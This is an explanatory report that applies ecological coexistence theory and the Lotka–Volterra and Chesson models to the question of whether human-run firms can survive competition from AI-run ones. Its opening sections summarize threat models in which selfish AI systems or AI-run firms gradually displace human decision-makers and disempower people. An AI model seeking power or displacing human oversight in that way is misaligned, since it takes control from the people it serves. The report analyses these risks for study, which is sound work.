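# Ecological Coexistence Theory and the Competition Between Human-Run and AI-Run Organizations

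## Can human-run and AI-run organizations persist side by side?

Coexistence theory is the part of ecology that explains why competing species can live in the same place for a long time, and why sometimes one of them dies out. Ecologists built it from laboratory experiments and simple equations, beginning with Georgii Gause's cultures of microorganisms in the 1930s. One of its main results is that a weaker competitor dies out under some conditions but survives under others, and ecologists can say fairly precisely which conditions matter.

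AI systems have begun to take over work inside companies, and several researchers expect companies that hand their decisions to AI to drive out companies that keep people in charge. These researchers draw on evolutionary theory, sometimes openly, but much less on ecology, the field in which biologists have studied whether the loser of a competition actually disappears. Coexistence theory applies to firms only by analogy, and parts of the analogy fit badly. For instance, a firm can change its type in an afternoon, unlike an organism.

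### Who runs an organization

In a human-run organization, people make the main decisions, such as what to sell, what to charge, whom to hire and where to invest. In an AI-run organization, AI systems make those decisions, even if people own it or do some of its work. The amount of automation doesn't determine which kind an organization is. An accounting firm whose three partners choose its clients and set its fees is human-run, even if software does all the bookkeeping. A delivery company whose AI system sets prices, plans routes and hires drivers is AI-run, even if it employs hundreds of people.

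In *Ten Principles of AI Agent Economics*, Yang and Zhai (2025) distinguish autonomy as a capability (what an AI system could do well with little oversight) from autonomy as a right (whether someone has given it the authority to allocate resources and carry out its own decisions). The definitions above are based on authority, so people remain in charge of a firm whose AI system may only give advice, however capable the system is. In practice, though, people can hold this authority without exercising it. If a manager approves every recommendation without reading it, the AI system is effectively making the decisions, and the firm is closer to being AI-run than its organization chart suggests.

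Many organizations fall between the two ends. *Why CEOs Need to Prepare for AI-Only Rivals*, a Boston Consulting Group article by Lukic, Kataeva and colleagues (2025), places the "frontier firm" and the AI-only firm on this range. In the frontier firm, a concept Microsoft introduced in April 2025, AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) do the core work while people oversee them. It is still human-run if the overseers make the main decisions. The AI-only firm is a network of specialized agents under a coordinating agent, with no human employees. Betsy Vereckey, writing for the MIT Sloan School of Management, describes the middle of the range as a network of people and AI agents.

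Mixed organizations may also compete with fully automated ones. *Creative destruction* (2026) describes an experimental market in which human producers working with AI agents competed against entirely AI systems. Consumers chose among more than 1,600 computer games.

### The argument for displacement

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023), of the Center for AI Safety, uses the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals vary, later individuals resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. Natural selection takes place wherever all three hold, and none of them requires genes or even living things. Hendrycks argues that AI systems meet these conditions because developers build many different systems and base new ones on old ones, and people copy the ones that work best.

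He then describes a hypothetical case of how this could happen in business. AI systems get cheaper and better. Companies give them routine work and check the results carefully. After months or years without a correction, the companies drop the checks to save money. A company that used to describe each advertisement in detail now asks for a new campaign. Tasks this open-ended may require access to bank accounts and the power to hire and fire, and companies grant those too. At every stage, the companies that delegate more do better than those that hold back. By the end, AI systems make the strategic decisions that chief executives make today.

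Hendrycks worries more about the character of those systems. He expects selection to favour "selfish" ones, meaning systems that spread at people's expense whether or not they intend to. But such systems would get their power from the displacement of human decision-makers, so this worry depends on the business scenario.

In Hendrycks's account, mixing people and AI does not protect a firm for long. Varied groups often decide better than uniform ones, and he accepts that this might keep people involved at first. But he argues that people stop contributing once AI is better at nearly every kind of thinking, and he compares the mixed group to a jury of adults and toddlers. He concludes that all-AI groups win unless humans add value. He leaves the strength of selection open, writing that it will be high if AI systems adapt rapidly, if there are many varied ones, or if economic or international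 competition is intense. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) restates the argument but draws heavily on Hendrycks's paper, so it adds little independent support.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion without assuming that AI systems are selfish. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve people reasonably well because people steer them deliberately, by voting and by choosing what to buy, and, more importantly, because these systems cannot run without human labour and thought. In the United States, payments for labour make up around 60% of GDP and consumer spending around 70%. People earn money by working and spend it on what they want, so the economy produces roughly what people want. If AI does the work instead, money stops flowing mainly to workers, and the link between what people want and what the economy produces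 weakens.

This can happen if each company and government just follows its own incentives, without anyone planning it or any AI system seizing power. Kulveit and colleagues list several incentives for companies to use AI systems instead of people. AI systems are likely to make faster and eventually better decisions. A company can copy an AI system for the cost of the computing, whereas a human expert takes years to train. Governments tax and regulate human labour heavily and AI systems hardly at all. Once people expect a kind of work to disappear, they stop training for it, which speeds up its disappearance.

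The paper's conclusion is firmer in the executive summary than in the detailed discussion. In the discussion, companies with strict human oversight would "likely" suffer a competitive disadvantage, "potentially" to the point of becoming uncompetitive. According to the executive summary, "Those who resist these pressures will eventually be displaced by those who do not."

Both arguments need the step in that sentence. If AI-run firms are cheaper and faster, they will gain ground, but it doesn't follow that human-run firms will keep losing until none remain. They could lose most of their customers and keep the rest. Hendrycks supports the step by analogy with a clothing company that insists on manual looms and loses to companies with industrial ones. Such a company would surely lose if it sold the same cloth to the same buyers, but the analogy doesn't cover a weaver whose buyers want handwoven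 cloth and will pay for it.

Hendrycks expects AI to surpass people at essentially any task, including creative and social ones, which would leave human-run firms no skill to specialize in. But these firms might be protected even without superior skill, because some customers may care who made a product and laws may reserve certain decisions for people. Whether such protections are strong enough, and whether AI-run firms could get around them, are empirical questions that the selection argument alone cannot settle.

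*AI and the Economy* (2026) sorts a firm's possible responses to AI into adopting it, differentiating by offering something AI cannot easily replicate, and competing against it directly. The displacement arguments concentrate on adoption and direct competition. Differentiation gets much less attention, though it is the response that could allow human-run organizations to persist. Some writers treat displacement as background. *Looking back from 2041*, an imagined history on the Effective Altruism Forum, refers in passing to "the human-run firms they replaced".

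The starting premise is also open to some doubt. *AI risks turning organizations into self-serving organisms if humans removed*, a University of Ottawa press release by Logothetis, summarizes a study by Mayur Joshi, Ioanna Constantiou and Marta Stelmaszak. They argue that replacing people with AI in scanning and interpreting an organization's surroundings makes the work more efficient, but may also stop its members from noticing when those surroundings change. Their paper is theoretical, so it gives a reason for caution but doesn't measure how much AI-run firms would suffer.

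### The ecological vocabulary

A few terms from ecology make the disputed step easier to examine.

A *population* is all the members of one kind in a given place. Here, the human-run organizations in a market form one population and the AI-run organizations form another. Yang and Zhai also use the language of species, but they apply it to AI systems that pursue their own survival, and they expect such systems to stay uncommon. An AI-run organization need not pursue its own survival, and it can compete with human-run ones while faithfully serving its human owners.

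The *growth rate per member* is a population's net change over a period, divided by its size. Animal populations change through births, deaths and migration, while populations of firms change through foundings, closures and conversions. For example, if a market has 200 human-run firms, and in one year founders start 12 more, 8 close, and 10 convert by handing their main decisions to AI systems, the growth rate per member is (12 − 8 − 10) / 200 = −0.03, or minus 3% a year. The population shrinks even though foundings exceed closures, because of the conversions, which a count of bankruptcies would miss.

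*Carrying capacity* is the population size that an environment can sustain. A population grows when it is below capacity and shrinks when it is above, and its growth rate per member is zero at capacity. A town has enough demand for only so many bakeries, and an extra one will eventually push one of them out of business. That number can change, as when a new supermarket with its own ovens lowers it for independent bakers.

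A *limiting factor* is anything that slows a population's growth and changes in response to the size of the competing populations. Food is a limiting factor because more animals leave less of it. Predators are too, if they multiply when prey is plentiful. A hard frost that kills the same fraction of insects however many there are is not a limiting factor, even if it kills many of them. For organizations, the obvious candidates are customers' spending, skilled workers, investment and computing power.

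A species' *niche* is its whole relationship with its surroundings, both the factors that limit it and its effects on those factors. In business the word usually means a small, specialized market, and Kulveit and colleagues use it that way when they suggest that human creators might survive in niche markets. An ecological niche can be enormous, and its size matters less for coexistence than how much it overlaps with a competitor's.

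The disputed step now seems to be an assumption about niches. Hendrycks, and Kulveit and colleagues, reason as if human-run and AI-run organizations depended on the same limiting factors in nearly the same way. Where that is true and nothing else protects the weaker side, ecological theory supports their argument, because even a slight advantage eventually eliminates the other competitor if it lasts. Where the niches differ, the weaker competitor can persist if its disadvantage is small enough relative to the difference. Kulveit and colleagues name systems ecology among the fields that research on human influence might draw on, but the comparison with coexistence theory is this report's inference from their argument.

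### Three meanings of coexistence

Whether human-run organizations will coexist with AI-run ones can be a question about survival, share or influence, and the answers can differ.

Survival means that some human-run organizations persist indefinitely, even if they are only a few hundred craft workshops. This is close to what ecologists mean by coexistence, since a rare species coexists with a common one as long as it doesn't die out.

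Share means that human-run organizations keep a substantial part of sales, jobs or assets. They can survive without doing so. If a population of 1,000 human-run firms grows by 2% a year and a population of 10 AI-run firms grows by 20%, with no limit on either, after 60 years there are about 3,300 human-run firms, but they make up less than 1% of the total. Real markets have limits, so the AI-run firms would eventually start taking customers from the human-run ones, whose growth rate would then fall and could turn negative. Ecological models of this kind of process can address both whether a population persists and how large it is.

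Influence means that people keep real control over how society develops. Ecological theory tracks population sizes, so it cannot directly settle whether they will. Influence also depends on who owns the AI-run organizations, who can tax and regulate them, and whether governments still answer to their citizens. People could keep their influence in a world with hardly any human-run companies if they owned the AI-run ones and voted on the rules those companies follow. It is just as possible that people would stay wealthy in absolute terms while their part in economic decisions shrinks, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. They compare human culture in such a world to Indigenous cultures in North America today, which are in some ways more vibrant than ever but have little influence on the states around them. (In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet even basic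 needs.) One measure they propose is the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems.

*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) separates questions in a similar way, though it models populations of humans and AI systems rather than firms. It distinguishes whether AI behaviour that benefits people emerges, whether it persists, and whether there is enough of it for humans to survive. In the model, this behaviour can emerge and persist at a level too low for humans to survive.

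A falling share of human-run organizations would still be a warning that people are losing influence, since AI systems would be making more of the decisions about investment and employment. But it would be an imprecise warning, because a human-run company can automate almost all of its labour, leaving its former workers with no wages to tax and no way to threaten a strike. An AI-run company, meanwhile, may depend on thousands of employees who earn taxable wages and can threaten to strike.

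## How one competitor excludes another

Competitive exclusion was a mathematical prediction before anyone observed it under controlled conditions. In the 1920s and early 1930s, J. B. S. Haldane, Vito Volterra and Alfred Lotka each worked out that when two species live on the same resource, any advantage lets one drive the other out. Gause, then in his early twenties and working in Moscow, set out to test whether real organisms behaved that way.

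### Gause's experiments

In *The Struggle for Existence* (1934), Gause experimented with three species of single-celled animals that eat bacteria: *Paramecium caudatum*, the smaller *Paramecium aurelia*, and *Stylonychia pustulata*. Each tube held 5 cubic centimetres of salt solution and a standard dose of one kind of bacterium. He started each species with 20 individuals. Every day he stirred the tube, took out a tenth of the liquid, counted the animals in it and threw it away. He then spun the tube in a centrifuge to sink the remaining animals and replaced the old liquid with fresh. This kept the food supply constant throughout the experiment.

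He followed 21 tubes for 25 days. Twelve held a single species and nine held pairs, with three tubes for each possible pair. Alone, each species settled at a fairly steady number. In the mixed tubes, one species always displaced the other. *P. aurelia* displaced *P. caudatum*, and both displaced *Stylonychia*. When the two *Paramecium* species shared a tube, both grew for about eight days, and *P. caudatum* began to decline only after they had used up all the room for growth.

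Gause repeated this contest in a cleaner medium to find out why. He compared the species by volume, since one *P. aurelia* is only about two-fifths the size of one *P. caudatum*. On the same food, *P. aurelia* alone reached 105 units of volume and *P. caudatum* alone reached 64, so he estimated that a unit of *P. caudatum* used 1.64 times as much food as a unit of *P. aurelia*. By the fifth day, the mixed culture held about 65 units of *P. aurelia* and 25 of *P. caudatum*. Together they used as much food as 65 + (25 × 1.64) = 106 units of *P. aurelia*, almost exactly what the tube could support. From then on, the two species could only grow enough to replace the animals removed in each daily sample. *P. aurelia* multiplied faster and made up more than its share of the replacements every day, until *P. caudatum* was gone.

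However, the winner depended on the conditions. The bacterium that Gause used as food gave off waste that held *P. caudatum* back. *The influence of biologically conditioned media* (Gause, Nastukova and Alpatov, 1934) found that, in a different medium, *P. caudatum* multiplied faster while *P. aurelia* tolerated waste better. Either species could have the advantage there, depending on whether speed or tolerance mattered more.

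*P. caudatum* also survived alongside a different rival, *Paramecium bursaria*, in tubes that contained both bacteria and yeast. Macmillan's *Competitive Exclusion or Coexistence?*, a textbook summary, gives the standard explanation that *P. caudatum* and *P. aurelia* both ate mainly floating bacteria, while *P. bursaria* ate mainly yeast. This explanation may be incomplete. Researchers who re-examined Gause's work on *Paramecium* and yeast concluded that bacteria had contaminated the cultures. *P. bursaria* also has green algae living inside it, which may supply it with sugars and produce chemicals that harm its rivals. *Ingredients for protist coexistence* describes an experiment to separate those effects from competition for food. Extra food from the algae would still mean that different things limit the two species, but chemical harm to rivals would be a different mechanism.

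### From experiments to a principle

Gause claimed less than his reputation suggests. He credited the mathematical prediction to Haldane, Volterra and Lotka and presented his test-tube experiments as a test of it. He also pointed out that his tubes contained only one niche, while nature has many, so closely related species, such as terns, can live side by side in slightly different niches.

The American biologist Garrett Hardin gave the general principle its usual wording in *The Competitive Exclusion Principle* (1960): "Complete competitors cannot coexist." He said he chose all four words for their ambiguity, because nobody yet knew the exact limits of the principle. Roughly, he meant that if two populations that don't interbreed occupy the same niche in the same territory, and one multiplies even slightly faster, the other will eventually die out. He added the axiom of inequality, that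 no two things in the real world are precisely equal. One population will therefore always multiply slightly faster, so sharing a niche and territory is enough for exclusion.

Hardin illustrated this with an imaginary savings bank that pays one of its two depositors 2% interest and the other 2.01%. Whenever their combined savings reach two million dollars, the bank takes one million, in proportion to what each depositor holds. The second depositor eventually has all the money, but this can take a very long time. If the two start out equal, the first depositor's share takes about 47,000 years to fall to 1%.

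Evidence from other animals was less consistent. Hardin cited the American ecologist Thomas Park, who spent more than a decade keeping two species of flour beetle together in closed containers. One species always died out, but not always the same one, even when Park tried to hold conditions constant. *Mechanisms promoting biodiversity in ecosystems* (Kang, Niu and Wang, 2024) lists Park's beetles as a violation of the principle because two species lived on the same flour for more than two years. Both accounts can be true if exclusion is slow, since one species could still die out after two years of living together.

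Hardin thought the principle applied to business as well. He quoted the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand, who argued in 1883 that if two merchants sell identical products, whichever one cuts prices takes all the customers. Hardin believed that unrestrained competition therefore ends in monopoly. To avoid this, businesses form cartels or make their products slightly different, and governments pass laws against monopolies. If he was right, human-run firms that differentiate themselves from AI-run competitors would be using an old defence against exclusion.

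### The competition equations

Hardin's wording doesn't show how similar two competitors have to be before one excludes the other. The equations that Gause took from Volterra do. Ecologists call them the Lotka–Volterra competition equations:

dN₁/dt = r₁N₁ (K₁ − N₁ − α₁₂N₂) / K₁

dN₂/dt = r₂N₂ (K₂ − N₂ − α₂₁N₁) / K₂

N₁ and N₂ are the sizes of the two populations, and dN₁/dt and dN₂/dt are the rates at which they change. The growth rates r₁ and r₂ are per member, when there is plenty of room, and K₁ and K₂ are the carrying capacities. The competition coefficient α₁₂ measures how much one more member of species 2 slows species 1's growth, compared with one more member of species 1. If α₁₂ is 0.5, two members of species 2 slow that growth as much as one member of species 1 does. The coefficient α₂₁ measures the effect of species 1 on species 2.

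The outcome depends on whether each species can grow when it is rare. Suppose species 2 is alone at its carrying capacity, so N₂ = K₂, and a few members of species 1 arrive. N₁ is close to zero, and the growth rate per member of species 1 is about r₁(K₁ − α₁₂K₂) / K₁. This is positive if K₁ is larger than α₁₂K₂. By the same reasoning, species 2 can grow in a world full of species 1 if K₂ is larger than α₂₁K₁. Each condition can hold or fail, which gives four outcomes:

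| | Species 2 grows when rare (K₂ > α₂₁K₁) | Species 2 shrinks when rare (K₂ < α₂₁K₁) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Species 1 grows when rare (K₁ > α₁₂K₂) | Both coexist | Species 1 wins |
| Species 1 shrinks when rare (K₁ < α₁₂K₂) | Species 2 wins | The species that starts far enough ahead wins |

When both conditions hold, the populations settle at N₁ = (K₁ − α₁₂K₂) / (1 − α₁₂α₂₁) and N₂ = (K₂ − α₂₁K₁) / (1 − α₁₂α₂₁). Multiplying the two conditions shows that the product α₁₂α₂₁ must be less than 1, which means that the two species must, on the whole, limit themselves more than they limit each other. When both conditions fail, the product is greater than 1. The populations can still balance at one point, but any small disturbance grows until one species is gone.

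A numerical example may help. Let K₁ be 100 and K₂ be 80, so that species 2 is the weaker competitor, and let both coefficients be 0.6. Species 1 can grow when rare, because 100 is more than 0.6 × 80 = 48. So can species 2, because 80 is more than 0.6 × 100 = 60. They coexist at about 81 and 31. The weaker species survives, though with well under half the numbers it would have alone. If both coefficients rise to 0.9, species 2 now needs a carrying capacity above 90, doesn't have one, and dies out. If they rise to 1.5, neither species can invade the other and the result depends on the starting numbers. The carrying capacities are the same in all three cases. (Chesson's theory, which comes next, separates the two influences at work here into niche overlap and the fitness ratio.)

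The growth rates r₁ and r₂ appear in neither condition. In these equations, they affect how fast the competition proceeds but not which populations survive, except when both species fail the test. In that case, faster growth can help one species get far enough ahead to exclude the other. This matters because the displacement argument relies heavily on how quickly AI systems can be copied and put to work. In this model, faster growth would let a population of AI-run firms take its part of a market sooner, but would not by itself let it take the rest.

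Speed does matter when something keeps removing members of both populations, as Gause did every day. In his *Paramecium* experiment, the competition coefficients were 1.64 and 0.61, which multiply to 1, and 1.64 times the carrying capacity of *P. caudatum* (64) equals that of *P. aurelia* (105). These values make the two species exactly tied, partly because Gause had calculated the coefficients from the carrying capacities. Without removals, a full tube could have stayed at any mixture of the two. But after he removed a tenth of the animals on the fifth day, *P. aurelia* grows back in the equations at about 10% a day and *P. caudatum* at about 7%.

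Kang and colleagues describe a calculation by Wang and Liu, who started from two species eating one shared resource that recovers quickly. When they reduced this model to the Lotka–Volterra form, the competition coefficients had to multiply to exactly 1. The two species then can't both meet their conditions for growing when rare, so one wins unless there is a perfect tie. Anyone who lets two species coexist in these equations is therefore assuming, perhaps without noticing, that something besides one shared resource limits them.

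### Competition for a resource

The coefficients in the equations don't show what causes competition, because food shortage and poisoning can produce the same α. The American ecologist David Tilman took a more mechanistic approach and modeled the resource itself.

Let R be the amount of the resource that remains available. In the simplest version, a species' growth rate per member is aR − d, where a measures how well the species turns the resource into growth and d is its death rate. Growth is zero when R = d/a, a level Tilman called R* ("R star"). The population grows when R is above R* and shrinks when R is below it.

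Suppose species A has a = 0.01 and d = 0.05, so its R* is 5. Species B has a = 0.03 and d = 0.3, so its R* is 10. When the resource is plentiful, say at 50 units, B grows at 1.2 per day and A at only 0.45. If B is alone, it multiplies until it has eaten the resource down to 10 units. Then a few members of A arrive. A can still grow at 10 units, and its growth pulls the resource below 10, so B starts to shrink. A keeps growing until the resource is down to 5, where B loses members at a rate of 0.15 per day. B eventually dies out, even though it grew almost three times as fast as A when the resource was plentiful.

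Under the R* rule, when several species compete for one resource, the species that can maintain its population at the lowest level of that resource displaces the others. For a firm, the closest equivalent to that level is the lowest price at which it breaks even. The rule assumes that the species affect one another only by using up the resource. The outcome also depends on each species' death rate, so a change that kills more of one species than of another can reverse it.

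Two species can coexist on two resources if each has the lower R* for a different one. Each species can then run short of the resource it is worse at using, while its rival runs short of the other. Coexistence is stable if each species also uses relatively more of the resource that limits it most, because its growth then limits its own population more than its rival's. The supply of resources must also suit both species. If one resource is so scarce that it limits both, the species with the lower R* for it excludes the other.

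Tilman tested this in the 1970s with diatoms, single-celled algae that build glassy shells and need silicate as well as phosphate. He grew *Asterionella formosa* and *Cyclotella meneghiniana* separately and measured how each responded to a shortage of either nutrient. *Asterionella* could grow on less phosphate and *Cyclotella* on less silicate. He used these measurements to predict what would happen when the two grew together. *Asterionella* won when phosphate limited both species, *Cyclotella* won when silicate did, and they coexisted at intermediate ratios, where a different nutrient limited each. In a later experiment with Mattson and Langer, *Asterionella* competed for silicate with another diatom, *Synedra*. Grown alone, *Synedra* had reduced silicate to a lower level than *Asterionella* had, and it displaced *Asterionella* when they grew together.

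There is less evidence for larger organisms, mainly because it is hard to make only one resource limiting. A rival theory of plant competition gives more weight to growth rate, and some experiments have supported it.

### Counting limiting factors

Robert MacArthur and Richard Levins extended the argument in the 1960s to any number of species and resources. In 1970 Simon Levin generalized it further, showing that species cannot outnumber limiting factors at a stable equilibrium.

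Species that outnumber their limiting factors can almost never coexist at equilibrium, because there are more equations to satisfy than unknowns. Every population's growth rate must be zero, which gives one equation for each species, and the unknowns are the levels of the limiting factors. With two species and one factor, a single level has to satisfy two equations, which happens only if both species have zero growth at exactly the same level. With three species and two factors, there are three equations and two unknowns, and so on. According to Kang and colleagues, coexistence then requires parameter values that have measure zero, meaning that a random choice of values would practically never hit them.

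Levin's version counts limiting factors of any kind, not just food. When researchers grew two kinds of glucose-eating bacteria together in a continuously fed culture, one always displaced the other. When they added a protozoan that eats both kinds, the bacteria coexisted. Glucose had been the only limiting factor, and the predator added another. Species can also create factors for each other. In some microbial cultures, several species live on a single supplied sugar because they feed on one another's waste.

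The result sets a maximum and doesn't promise that this many species will survive. Two limiting factors make room for two species at most, and one species can still win if it does better under both. The exclusion argument also rests on several assumptions:

- Conditions stay constant, so that the same species has the advantage throughout.
- The populations mix well, so that every individual faces the same levels of the limiting factors.
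- Traits stay fixed. Neither species evolves, learns or switches to a different food.
- The contest has enough time to finish.

The assumption about traits looks especially weak for firms, since they can change type so quickly.

The whole argument also assumes that populations are large enough to press on their limiting factors, which isn't always true. Savile (1960) found in *Limitations of the Competitive Exclusion Principle* that harsh physical conditions in the high Arctic often override competition, and that related plants with extremely similar requirements often grow together there.

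### The paradox of the plankton

In 1961 the ecologist G. Evelyn Hutchinson pointed to a case where the prediction seemed to fail. Plant plankton drift in open water, which looks about as uniform as any habitat. All the species need light and much the same few nutrients, which are very scarce in summer, so competition should be severe. One species, or a handful, should have taken over, yet a lake or a patch of sea can contain dozens or hundreds.

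Hutchinson's main answer was that conditions in the water don't stay the same for long enough. He compared the time one species needs to exclude another with the time it takes for conditions to change. If exclusion is much quicker, the leading species excludes its rivals. If the two times are similar, conditions change before it can do so, a different species takes the lead, and the community never reaches equilibrium. Changing conditions can save the weaker species only if they favour different species at different times, in ways that a later section describes.

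The water is also less uniform than it looks. Kang and colleagues report that sampling at Castle Lake in California in the 1970s found different plankton species clumped in different patches, and that the Tara Oceans expedition found marine communities layered by depth, mainly because of temperature. Even in steady conditions, competing species do not always reach equilibrium. In computer models by Huisman and Weissing (1999), competition for several resources caused cycles and chaotic swings in which many more species persisted than there were resources. Benincà and colleagues later found chaos over six years in a plankton community from the Baltic Sea.

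Levin's result still stands, but it applies only at a stable equilibrium. This makes it less useful for forecasting, because an observer has to know whether a given market or lake is near equilibrium before concluding that the weaker competitor will be eliminated. For firms, the most useful idea is probably Hutchinson's comparison between how long exclusion takes and how often conditions change. If AI-run firms had a small cost advantage that would take thirty years to eliminate their rivals, and technology or regulation upset the industry every five years, exclusion might never be complete. If the advantage were large enough to eliminate the rivals in three years, such a change would be unlikely to come in time to save them.

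### Is the principle circular?

It is hard to see what evidence could count against the principle of competitive exclusion. If two similar species live together for years, a believer in the principle concludes that they must have different niches and looks for the difference. The search will always succeed, since no two species are identical. If the species had failed to coexist, the believer would have counted that as confirmation too.

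Hardin largely accepted this objection. He held that the principle was true as a matter of theory and that facts could neither prove nor disprove it. He compared it with Newton's first law, by which a body moves in a straight line unless a force acts on it. No body in the universe is free of gravity, so scientists can't test that law alone either. They test a whole system of laws together, and Hardin thought ecology should do the same.

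Lamont Cole's reply in *Science* a few months later, *Competitive Exclusion* (1960), argued that there was little justification for the principle as people usually stated it, and that a trite maxim could lead them to neglect important evidence. *Competitive exclusion, coexistence and community structure* supports his warning. It re-examines three well-known cases of exclusion in the wild, including the red and grey squirrels, and argues that ecologists had settled on competition while overlooking other explanations.

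Hardin's comparison with Newton is only partly convincing. Newtonian mechanics makes exact predictions once someone specifies the forces, but "complete competitors cannot coexist" predicts nothing until someone specifies what the species are competing for. A better reply is that ecologists can often identify and measure the limiting factors before the competitors meet. Tilman had already identified phosphate and silicate as the limiting factors for his diatoms, so if *Cyclotella* had won where phosphate was scarce, he could not have explained the result away by proposing a new niche.

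Gause had done something similar with yeast forty years earlier. He grew two species in sealed tubes, where the alcohol they produced eventually stopped their growth. He calculated the competition coefficients from the growth curves of the mixed cultures, then measured how much alcohol each species made per unit of volume to get a separate estimate of how strongly each should hold back the other. With some oxygen, the two methods agreed closely, giving 1.25 and 0.85 from the growth curves and 1.25 and 0.80 from the alcohol. Without oxygen, the growth curves gave 3.15 for the effect of the stronger alcohol producer on its rival, but the alcohol accounted for only 2.19. This mismatch could not have occurred if the theory were circular. Gause concluded from it that other waste products must be involved.

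Gause's yeast experiments tested the competition equations but not exclusion, because growth stopped before either species could drive out the other. They also show how much work an independent test requires, since Gause used 111 cultures in 1931 and another 168 in 1932 for just two species and essentially one limiting factor.

The same objection applies to claims about organizations. If a human-run law firm is still in business in 2050, it will be easy to say it must have had its own niche. To make a useful prediction, a forecaster would have to identify what limits such firms, such as the number of clients who will pay extra for a human lawyer, and measure it before the AI-run firms arrive.

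## Chesson's two kinds of coexistence mechanism

A forecaster who has measured what limits two competitors still needs a rule for predicting from those measurements which of them will survive. The ecologist Peter Chesson explains one such rule in *Ecological Niches and Diversity Maintenance*. It compares how much the competitors' niches overlap with how large an overall advantage one has over the other. Stabilizing mechanisms reduce the overlap, and equalizing mechanisms reduce the advantage.

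### The invasion test

As the last section described, ecologists can predict the outcome of competition by checking whether a few members of each species would increase in a world full of the other. This is called the invasion test. If both species pass, ecologists expect them to coexist, because each recovers whenever its numbers fall.

Barabás, D'Andrea and Stump (2018) spell out the test's assumptions in *Chesson's coexistence theory*. The newcomers must be too few to affect their surroundings, but numerous enough that chance doesn't decide whether they survive. The established population must have reached a lasting pattern in which its average growth is zero, though its numbers can swing widely. Chesson calls coexistence stable when species can recover from low numbers, even if their numbers keep fluctuating.

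For this report, the test is whether a few AI-run firms can gain ground in a market full of human-run firms, and whether a few human-run firms could do the same in a market that AI-run firms already fill. Human-run firms still dominate nearly every market, so events so far are mostly evidence about the first question, while the survival of human-run firms depends on the second.

### Deriving the condition

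The derivation starts from the Lotka–Volterra equations of the previous section, in a slightly different form:

growth rate per member of competitor 1 = r₁(1 − a₁₁N₁ − a₁₂N₂)

growth rate per member of competitor 2 = r₂(1 − a₂₁N₁ − a₂₂N₂)

Here a₁₂ is the fraction of competitor 1's maximum growth rate that one unit of competitor 2 takes away, and a₁₁ is the fraction that one unit of competitor 1 takes away from its own kind. The other two coefficients work the same way for competitor 2. (In the earlier notation, a₁₁ is 1/K₁ and a₁₂ is α₁₂/K₁.)

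When competitor 2 is alone, it settles at N₂ = 1/a₂₂, so a small population of competitor 1 grows at rate r₁(1 − a₁₂/a₂₂), which is positive if a₁₂ is smaller than a₂₂. Likewise, competitor 2 grows when rare if a₂₁ is smaller than a₁₁.

Chesson's theory rearranges these two conditions. In the version that Song, Barabás and Saavedra (2019), in *On the Consequences of the Interdependence of Stabilizing and Equalizing Mechanisms*, use for two competitors, the niche overlap is

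ρ = √(a₁₂a₂₁ / (a₁₁a₂₂))

and the fitness ratio, written κ₁/κ₂, is

κ₁/κ₂ = √(a₂₁a₂₂ / (a₁₁a₁₂))

Multiplying the two gives a₂₁/a₁₁. Competitor 2 passes its half of the test when this product is below 1, which means that κ₁/κ₂ is less than 1/ρ. Dividing ρ by the fitness ratio gives a₁₂/a₂₂, so competitor 1 passes when κ₁/κ₂ is greater than ρ. Both survive if

ρ < κ₁/κ₂ < 1/ρ

When competitor 1 enters a world full of competitor 2 instead of an empty one, it loses a fraction a₁₂/a₂₂ of its growth rate. The corresponding loss for competitor 2 is a₂₁/a₁₁. The overlap is the geometric mean of these two losses, which is why its formula has a square root, and the fitness ratio measures how unequal they are. *Competition contributes to both warm and cool range edges* calculates niche and fitness differences between plants from losses of this kind, comparing a species' growth on its own with its growth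 among established competitors.

Chesson gives the example of two species with an overlap of 2/3. One must then be more than 3/2 times as fit as the other to exclude it, whereas at full overlap any advantage is enough. In the last section's numerical example, the fitness ratio was 1.25 throughout. With competition coefficients of 0.6, the limit was 1.67. With coefficients of 0.9, it was 1.11, which was too low for species 2 to survive. Coefficients of 1.5 made the overlap greater than 1, so no fitness ratio could allow coexistence.

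Fitness has a different meaning here than in evolutionary biology. In a model of animals that share several kinds of food, Chesson takes how much a species could eat when food is most plentiful, subtracts what it needs to replace itself, and divides the result by how sensitive its growth is to shortage. For a firm, the nearest equivalent might be what it could earn in a market without competitors, minus what it needs to stay in business, adjusted for how badly lost sales hurt its growth. Barabás and colleagues prefer the term "competitive advantage", partly because the quantity depends on who the rivals are. On that view, an AI-run firm's fitness can differ from one market to the next.

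### A worked example

Suppose competitor 1 is the population of AI-run organizations in some market and competitor 2 is the human-run population. Let a₁₁ and a₂₂ both be 1, so that either population would reach a size of 1 if it had the market to itself. Let a₁₂ be 0.4, so that human-run organizations limit AI-run ones fairly weakly. The table shows what happens as a₂₁, the effect of AI-run organizations on human-run ones, increases. The numbers are made up for illustration.

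| a₂₁ | Niche overlap (ρ) | Fitness ratio | Limit (1/ρ) | Human-run share of the total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.4 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 2.50 | 50% |
| 0.7 | 0.53 | 1.32 | 1.89 | 33% |
| 0.9 | 0.60 | 1.50 | 1.67 | 14% |
| 1.1 | 0.66 | 1.66 | 1.51 | 0% |

At 0.9, both populations persist. A few AI-run organizations entering a human-run market would grow at 60% of their maximum rate. A few human-run organizations entering an AI-run market would grow at only 10% of theirs, but that is enough for them to survive. The AI-run population settles at about 0.94 and the human-run population at about 0.16, or about 14% of the total. At 1.1, human-run organizations shrink when they are rare, and AI-run ones exclude them.

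The human-run share falls gradually as a₂₁ approaches the boundary at 1. Just inside that boundary, a human-run population survives in the ecologist's sense but holds very little of the market, which is the difference between survival and share described in the first section.

### Stabilizing, equalizing and delay

In the last row of the table, either kind of mechanism could save the human-run population.

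A stabilizing change might reduce each population's effect on the other by 15%, for instance because the two begin to serve somewhat different customers. The fitness ratio stays at 1.66, but the overlap falls from 0.66 to 0.56 and the limit rises to 1.77. Human-run organizations then settle at about 9% of the total.

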